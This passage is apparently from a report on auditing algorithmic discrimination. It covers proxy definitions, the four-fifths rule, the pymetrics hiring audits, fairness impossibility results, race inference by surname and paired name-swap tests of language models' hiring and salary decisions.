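To count as a proxy, a value must predict the protected attribute and also be predictable from it. The second condition is needed because the inputs of a large model, taken together, nearly always predict a protected attribute. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym whose changing rooms are separated by sex. A locker number reveals the user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number, so the number is not a proxy. If a model uses the number to compute which changing room someone was in, the result is a proxy.

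Datta and colleagues tested their method on a decision tree that predicted income from census data on about 48,000 people, without sex as an input. The tree's first question was about "relationship", a field whose values include husband and wife. Their repair algorithm replaces parts of a model with constants until no unacceptable proxy exceeds the chosen limits. Here it removed a question about education further down the tree. The relationship question remained but had much less influence.

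The method needs white-box access, and the tested version handles trees, rule lists and linear models. It can also miss many small parts of a model that have little influence separately but a lot together. A person still has to judge whether each proxy is acceptable. In a set of Japanese credit records, for example, the tree first split applicants by whether they were unemployed. Unemployment was somewhat associated with sex, but a lender could justify considering it.

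### Rival definitions of proxy discrimination

People can agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it discriminates by proxy. Tschantz compares earlier definitions and finds that they combine seven relationships between the input, the attribute and the decision. The table applies them to the invented lender, whose blind model charges renters more than homeowners.

| Relationship | Meaning | The invented lender |
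|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The input can predict the attribute | 80% of renters belong to group B |
| Use | The input affects the decision | Renters pay $3.80 more than owners |
| Target unused | The model does not use the attribute itself | The lender deleted it |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions are associated with the attribute | Group B pays $2.28 more on average |
| Consequential use | Using the input causes that association | Without renting, everyone would pay the same |
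| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the input because it predicts the attribute | True of $1.80 of the $3.80 |
| Substitution | The model uses the input because it lacks the attribute | True of the same $1.80 |

Some writers call any input with capacity a proxy, while Datta and colleagues also require use. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz require capacity-induced use, so they would object only to the extra $1.80. As a matter of policy, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brings disparate-impact cases only where there is also a bottom-line impact. Under an equivalent policy for lending, a regulator would not bring a case against the bank with the hidden rule.

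Capacity alone is too broad a definition, because almost any two interesting facts about people are at least weakly correlated. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which is associated with race. A model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from the test has both capacity and use, but it would be odd to call the test result a proxy for race, since the variant has far more to do with the disease than race does.

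An auditor can separate such cases by training the model with and without the attribute and comparing the weights. When the invented lender restores the attribute, the weight on renting falls by 1.8, but the weight on the genetic test would hardly change.

The comparison can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose two inputs are always equal. Ridge regression, a method that spreads weight over overlapping inputs, gives each a weight of 0.5 when it has both and 1 when it has only one. An auditor would conclude that whichever input they started with was a proxy for the other. Tschantz thinks auditors have to use knowledge of the subject to settle such cases. Tschantz also doubts that any precise definition could ban proxy discrimination without missing much of it or prohibiting almost all classification.

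### What removing a proxy costs

Many proxies also carry legitimate information. The invented lender's predictions became much less accurate when it stopped using renting as an input. Removing either u or v would destroy the joint proxy, but if u recorded whether someone had missed a payment, removing u would also deprive the lender of that information.

Sharma measured how removing a flagged input affected the performance of a model that used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education because people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately likely to belong to the census category "some other race". The result was borderline at a Bayes factor of 3, and a lender that required a factor of 19 would have kept education in the model. Removing it lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

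A lender can sometimes remove only the revealing part of an input. For example, a very long credit history shows that someone is old, so the lender could treat all histories above a certain length as the same. Sharma generalises this by training an "adjuster", which adds a correction to each person's value so that no region of the input reveals group membership too clearly. With one type of adjuster, education kept between 51% and 89% of its contribution to the AUC, and it kept less when the adjustment was stronger.

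Joint proxies can undermine this adjustment too. The adjuster calculates each correction from the model's other inputs, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction and subtract it. Combined with those other inputs, the adjusted input may reveal as much about the deleted attribute as before, even if it looks harmless when an auditor examines it alone.

### Race in medical images

Research on medical images shows how hard it can be to identify what a model is detecting. Radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race and also tested them on images from other sources. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

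The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still performed well on X-rays filtered until no anatomy was visible, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with all of it, so a hospital could not hide race by cropping or blurring a particular part of the scan.

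How accurately a model can recover race depends on the kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race much less accurately and did not perform well across institutions. Experiments suggested that the models were relying on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

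Gichoya and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed, and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer could predict race, and they took this as a sign that diagnostic models were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a response to an early version of the research, argued that the test could not show that a network uses race. Its analogy is a network that sorts objects by colour. A new final layer might be able to sort the same objects by shape using the network's internal features, even though the original network does not use shape to identify colours. The test could only rule out the use of race, which it would do if the network failed.

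Glocker and colleagues examined more than 300,000 chest X-rays from two American datasets. Error rates differed between racial groups, but the groups also differed in age and health. In one dataset, 16% of scans from Black patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 27% of scans from white and Asian patients. Resampling the test data to correct for such differences removed part of the gap in error rates.

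According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), models trained to diagnose a single disease encode race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. This suggests that learning to diagnose the disease added little or no reliance on race. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, encoded race more strongly, so the result may not apply to every medical system.

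### Anonymised résumés

Employers often remove names from résumés before screening them, which is a form of fairness through unawareness. In a study set in Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested what the remaining text reveals to language models. They used a language model to write a neutral résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements, then made 40 variants of each, for a total of 4,100 résumés including the originals. The variants had identical qualifications but listed different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian.

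All 18 language models tested could identify the groups, with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, they also added the details back in stages. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly. Gender depended on an accumulation of weaker clues:

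| Details in the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.980 |

These scores probably overstate what a typical résumé reveals. The researchers deliberately used stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men, and human volunteers also identified the groups almost perfectly. But the experiment shows that removing names can leave plenty of information about gender and ethnicity.

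The models' hiring decisions also differed by group. When a model compared each variant with the neutral résumé for the same job, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian applicants generally did best, and those that suggested Malay or Indian applicants did worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions first did not reliably narrow the gap, which rose slightly on average, to 7.2 points.

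Since the rest of each résumé was the same, the added details must have caused the differences. It is harder to show that the models inferred ethnicity and acted on it, because a detail such as a robotics club might also suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues found similar rankings in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, so job skills are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. They also tested four models by changing only the applicant's language, and the version that suggested a Chinese applicant won most often in all four. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but a model might still have treated Mandarin as useful in a country where about three quarters of residents are Chinese.

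A language model can also add information about gender while writing a résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and combined each with 40 male and female names, half German and half Turkish. They asked several language models to write a résumé for every combination, or 1,200 per model. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms.

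A simple classifier using only word counts could still predict the gender of the deleted name. Its accuracy was 82.5% for résumés written by ChatGPT, 87.7% for Gemini and 67.0% for a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, ChatGPT tended to use the gendered equivalent, *Fachmann*. The researchers had converted *Fachmann* and its female form, *Fachfrau*, into a single term, but the classifier could still detect whether a résumé used that term or *Fachkraft*.

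The classifier could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with accuracy between 50% and 52% for the same three models. The résumés may still have contained information about ethnicity. The classifier added up evidence from individual words, so, like a linear model with u and v, it could have missed words that were informative only in combination.

### Recoverable does not mean used

Leininger and colleagues warn against treating their results as direct evidence of discriminatory hiring. An employer's screening system might ignore the word *Fachkraft* altogether. A model's decisions can depend on an attribute only if its inputs contain information about that attribute, and even then the model may not use it.

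The records with u and v show why an auditor needs to test a lender's decisions as well as its inputs. Suppose one lender approves everyone with u = 1. This is 50% of each group, so its decisions reveal nothing about the attribute. A second lender with the same records approves everyone whose u and v match, which is 90% of people with a = 0 and 10% of people with a = 1. A model trained to predict the attribute from the inputs would be right 90% of the time at both lenders. To tell the lenders apart, the auditor would have to examine their decisions, or change the inputs and see which decisions change.

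## Comparing outcomes between groups

An auditor with a record of a model's decisions and each person's group can compare outcomes between groups without knowing how the model works. American regulators began judging hiring tests this way decades before employers used machine learning, and the threshold they set is still the best known in bias auditing.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their four-fifths rule, it is a sign of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8). Adverse impact means that the selection procedure puts the group at a substantial disadvantage.

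A low ratio can also arise by chance, so auditors usually add a test of statistical significance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96 in this formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator estimates how much the difference would vary by chance if both groups had the same probability of selection. In that case, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

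| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.31 |

Only the second employer meets both conditions. The first has the lowest ratio but too few applicants to rule out chance. The third almost certainly favours men, and 300 more women would have got through at the men's rate, but its ratio is well above 0.8.

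The impact ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If an employer accepts 98% of men and 92% of women, the impact ratio for acceptances is 0.94, but the employer rejects women at four times the rate of men.

The rule's official status is now in doubt. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the employment discrimination law the guidelines interpret.

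### How pooling changes the result

An impact ratio can change completely when an auditor combines several jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Second job | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule badly, but the pooled selection rates are equal. A woman rejected for the first job gains nothing from the second employer's preference for women. The jobs may also differ in pay and status. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for jobs in finance.

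Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any job. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with no difference between men and women. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women apply for the second, the employer accepts 68 of the 100 men and 32 of the 100 women. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although the ratio in each job is 1.0.

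### How pymetrics tested its models

The hiring company pymetrics is a large real-world example. Job applicants played its online games, which were designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish employees who already did the job well, typically 50 to 100 people, from a sample of other players. The model then scored new applicants by how closely their play resembled that of the successful employees.

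The models did not receive race or gender, but pymetrics still tested them for bias. It assembled a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and gender, with equal proportions from each demographic group. Its software searched for the game features that gave the best predictions with the least disparity, and pymetrics tested each candidate model on the bias group. A model had to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 at both the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. If no model passed, pymetrics was supposed to deploy none.

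*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes an outside audit of this process in the summer of 2020. The auditors read the source code and the records of seven completed models, and had the full data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models' inputs contained no demographic information or obvious proxies such as zip codes.

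The auditors also tried to get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the data on successful employees. The software either removed the bias or stopped. A pymetrics data scientist could still have uploaded an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard.

The auditors also checked how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. This could have distorted Black players' scores, because their pattern of missing values differed from that of several other groups. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the impact ratios changed little.

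The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. The company funded the audit through a grant to their university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings. Some of its employees co-authored the paper but did not alter the results.

The audit covered only the tests that pymetrics ran before deploying a model. It did not examine the company's later checks on real applicants, whether the games predicted job performance, or results for combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. The auditors also warned that the bias group might not resemble the people who applied for a particular job.

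### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues then obtained records of the models' recommendations between December 2018 and December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position. The researchers treated the others as rejected, because a typical position received about 2,400 applications and managers were unlikely to read them all.

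Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and White applicants, was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with the same result.

Pooling was at odds with the company's own written instructions. These told staff to repeat the test for every combination of position and location, as Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, report. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, many failed:

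| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected set | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the models had matched the top group's rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

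At a 5% threshold, 772 tests of a fair system could produce about 39 significant results by chance. To account for this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard method that tightens the threshold so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. They note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

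The positions with adverse impact made up 10.6% of those tested but received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. This may be partly because a disparity is easier to detect where more people apply.

Combining race and gender revealed more adverse impact, with 43.8% of applications from Black women going to positions where the models had an adverse impact on Black women as a group. This comparison was stricter than the one for race alone because it measured each group against the highest rate among more groups. The 2020 auditors had agreed with pymetrics not to test such combinations, which the auditors said the EEOC did not treat as protected groups.

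These results do not contradict the 2020 audit, which established that pymetrics ran its tests as described, whereas Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened when real people applied. The researchers could not see how the models were developed, so they could not determine why the models had failed despite the company's tests. One likely reason, which the auditors had warned about, is that a model can treat a balanced sample of past players evenly but produce a low ratio for a job that attracts different people from each group. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

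### Repeated rejection

Comparisons between groups can also miss harm to individuals. The company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who applied to several employers did not get a new assessment from each. Some employers also shared a model. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If four employers each independently rejected 42% of applicants, only about 3% of people would be rejected by all four.

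To see whether independent decisions would look different, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what one would expect by chance. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant might fail repeatedly even if every employer used a different test. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

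The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. When they limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, a person had to apply to 25 positions for the chance of being rejected by all of them to fall below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

### What a disparity leaves open

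Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation under Title VII, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer can argue that its test measures something the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues could not assess this defence because they did not know how well applicants would have performed. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served its clients equally well.

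The study also lacked records of what the same employers would have decided without the models. It shows that disparities existed, but human recruiters might have produced larger or smaller ones. The data therefore don't support the claim in the article for Stanford HAI that the tools "increase racial bias".

Auditors often try to settle whether a disparity is justified by checking how the selected people turned out. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the members of that group who do get loans should be unusually safe borrowers. But this comparison can mislead even when the auditor has perfect data. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true risk and refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%:

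| True risk of default | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 20 | Approve |
| 15% | 20 | 40 | Approve |
| 30% | 20 | 40 | Refuse |

The lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. It approves 80 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. The impact ratio is 0.75, which suggests that the lender is too strict with group B. But 7.5% of approved borrowers in group A default, compared with 11.7% in group B, which suggests that the lender is too lenient with group B.

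Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The lender's standard determines what happens to marginal applicants, those close to the cutoff, but each group's default rate also includes borrowers far from it. Group A has more very safe borrowers, who would get loans under almost any standard and lower its default rate.

The same problem can hide discrimination. Suppose the safest applicants in group B have a default risk of 7.5% instead of 5%. The lender approves only these applicants from group B but still approves people in group A with a risk of 15%. Now 7.5% of borrowers in each group default, so the comparison shows no difference, even though the lender rejects people in group B who would have got loans in group A.

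Ideally, an auditor would compare people right at the cutoff. That requires a good measure of their risk, and the only one available may be the score being audited. The profit test that Coots and colleagues used on the fintech lender is less vulnerable to this problem because it accounts for each loan's price.

### Measures that cannot all be equal

Auditors can also reach different conclusions about the same tool depending on how they compare its errors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant roughly the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

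Both claims could be true because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the false positive rate depends on the base rate (the share of a group that reoffends), precision (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders the tool flags).

False positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

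Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Total flagged, so that 60% reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
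| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

No adjustment to the tool can close the gap in the third measure while keeping the first two equal. To raise the second group's false positive rate to 40%, the court would have to flag another 160 people who would not reoffend, and precision in that group would fall to 39%. To lower the first group's rate to 17% at the same precision, the court would have to miss about three quarters of that group's reoffenders.

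Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have not yet been turned into decisions. Suppose people who reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score, y. If the scores are also calibrated, each group's overall average must equal its base rate:

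bx + (1 − b)y = b

Rearranging gives y / (1 − x) = b / (1 − b). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect predictor, which gives every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

These results apply to human judgement as much as to algorithms. They mean an auditor can nearly always find a measure on which a tool treats groups unequally, and a company can often find one on which it treats them equally. The choice of measure therefore needs a reason. A court most worried about jailing harmless people has reason to look at false positives, while a lender that sets prices needs calibration. In the 2020 audit of pymetrics, the auditors agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule.

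The arithmetic does not justify every gap in error rates, because it relies on base rates that may be wrong. Courts usually record arrests or convictions, so if police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, that group's recorded rate of reoffending will be too high.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

A calibration check compares predictions with the outcome the model was trained to predict. If that outcome is a poor measure of what matters, a biased model can pass. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case. American hospitals were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

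At the hospital in the study, the predictions were well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. As a made-up example, suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,500 to a Black patient's. A prediction of $6,000 would then be correct for a white patient with three illnesses and for a Black patient with four.

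The researchers could detect the problem because they had medical records as well as costs. An auditor with only the scores and the costs would have found nothing wrong. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

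Hiring models can have the same flaw. The pymetrics models learned to recognise people who resembled a client's successful employees. If a client's managers underrated Black employees, a model could match their ratings accurately and still undervalue Black applicants. Checking the model against those ratings would not reveal this.

### Audits without demographic records

All these comparisons require data on which group each person belongs to, and organisations often lack it. Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants in the pymetrics data. The company had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but clients could decide whether the company collected such data, which may explain some of the difference.

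Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, in line with EEOC guidance. For Black applicants, this left 772 of the 1,746 positions, or 44%. They could not test the rest, so they expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected. Their percentages might be too high or too low, because people who report their race may differ from those who do not.

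Official statistics cannot fill this gap. American companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workforce demographics each year, but the reports contain totals for employees, not the results of individual applicants. The EEOC (2026) proposed ending this requirement in July 2026.

Some auditors infer race instead. The most common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone with that surname, then adjusts for where members of each race live:

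P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product for every race

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 4 in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives a White-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%.

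Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, tested the method on 200,000 small-business owners who had reported their race when they applied for pandemic loans. Li assigned each person to their most probable group:

| Self-reported group | Share of people given this label who belonged to the group | Share of the group given this label |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 90% | 84% |
| Black | 69% | 68% |
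| Hispanic | 91% | 79% |
| White | 88% | 93% |

The method did worst for Black people, who often share surnames with White people. It also gave no answer for names missing from its lists, and many African and Eastern European names were missing. Li's own neural network, which also used first names, correctly identified 85% of Black borrowers, but a third of the people it labelled Black belonged to other groups.

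These errors can hide a disparity. Suppose an employer selects 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If 31% of the people an auditor labels as Black are really White, and 12% of those labelled as White are really Black, the selection rates will appear to be about 50% and 58%. The apparent ratio is 0.85, so the employer appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

This calculation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the decisions, which may not be true. The method is more likely to mislabel Black people who live in mostly White areas. If these people are also wealthier than other Black applicants, a lender will probably approve them more often, and the auditor will count them as White. The disparity will then look larger than it should. An auditor can check which error has the larger effect by asking a sample of applicants to report their race and comparing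 their answers with the labels and decisions.

Bommasani and colleagues could not use the method because they did not have applicants' names. It would also have suited their data poorly, since it relies on American census records and many of the applicants lived outside the United States, with London the most common city in the data.

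## Changing one detail and comparing the answers

Real applicants differ in many ways besides race or sex, so a gap in decisions between groups does not show what caused it. A paired test avoids this problem by submitting two applications that are the same except for one signal of a protected attribute, often a name, and comparing the decisions. Social scientists widely consider such experiments a gold standard for detecting discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025).

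### From employers to models

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an influential example in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés bearing distinctively White or Black names. The résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the larger experiment that Bommasani and colleagues later reanalysed, and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

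An experimenter can send each employer only a limited number of applications before someone becomes suspicious. A model can receive thousands, including both versions of the same one. A typical test of a model has five steps:

1. Choose an attribute and a signal of it, such as a list of names.
2. Write applications that the model might either accept or reject, since a model that accepts everyone will show no gap.
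3. Copy each application and change only the signal.
4. Submit the copies separately, several times if the model's answers vary.
5. Compare the answers pair by pair.

### Changing a field the model does not receive

The test works only if the auditor changes something the model receives. A blind model does not receive a person's recorded race or sex, so switching either one cannot change its output.

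The invented lender's blind model, for example, charges every renter $4.40. If an auditor changes a renter's record from group B to group A, the charge is still $4.40, although $1.80 of it is there only because most renters belong to group B. The lender could repeat this test for a million borrowers and truthfully report that no decision changed. That would confirm only the input claim, which the list of inputs already proves.

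Changing whether someone rents would change the charge, but partly because renting is itself connected with risk. A name is a more useful detail to change because it has no legitimate bearing on whether someone can do a job.

### Names on 24,024 pairs of profiles

Gao and colleagues adapted Kline, Rose and Walters's design to 14 language models released between 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 entry-level American job postings, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one candidate at a time and had it output "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

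Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White candidate gets a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black candidate does, the gap is (b − c) / 24,024. To check whether it could be due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference on average, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini.

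| Model | Only White candidate gets a yes (b) | Only Black candidate gets a yes (c) | Gap in percentage points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that favoured White names. Nine models favoured Black names, although two of those gaps lose significance after a correction for testing 14 models, and four models showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the other 12 models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

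Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first pushed models towards favouring minority candidates and then towards neutrality. The test can't confirm this explanation. The contrast between generations of models also depends on a single model from 2023, which answered yes for 91% of candidates.

A gap near zero also does not rule out an effect of names on individual answers. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, but the changes helped White and Black candidates about equally often. The model may have reacted to particular names rather than to race, or its answers may have varied independently of the names.

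### Which signal made the difference

Résumés can reveal gender through more than a name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, presenting the applicant as a man or a woman from one of six racial or ethnic groups. The applicant's qualifications and past jobs stayed the same, but the versions differed in names, honorifics, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

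Five models, mostly from older generations, estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

The models could have been responding to gender or to the descriptive words. To find out, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each gender's name, honorific and pronouns with each gender's descriptions. The table shows how much each change raised the ordinary recruiter's salary estimate, for the four models still available:

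| Model | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the advantage of the male versions came from the descriptions. This helps reconcile the result with Gao and colleagues' test, where the same model favoured women for interviews when only the names differed. The effect of the descriptions could still harm women in practice. Keita and colleagues chose the words because earlier research had found that recommendation letters more often describe women as warm and men as assertive.

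Even a test that changes only names has this problem, because a name can also suggest a person's education, income and citizenship. If the Black names on an auditor's list are more common in poorer families, the test measures a reaction to race and class together. Using many names prevents one unusual name from distorting the result, but it doesn't remove an association that most of the names share.

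The model may also fail to detect the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models which group each version represented, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. Comparing the Black and White versions was therefore closer to comparing a Black applicant with one of unstated race.

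An auditor also learns nothing about signals the test leaves out. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. A test that changed only the names on résumés written in standard English could not have detected this effect.

Changing one detail can also produce an implausible person. Suppose an auditor takes a married woman's record from the census data that Datta and colleagues used and changes her sex to male, but leaves her listed as a wife. That combination appeared rarely or never in the model's training data, so the model's answer may reveal little about how it treats real men.

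### When the model has to choose

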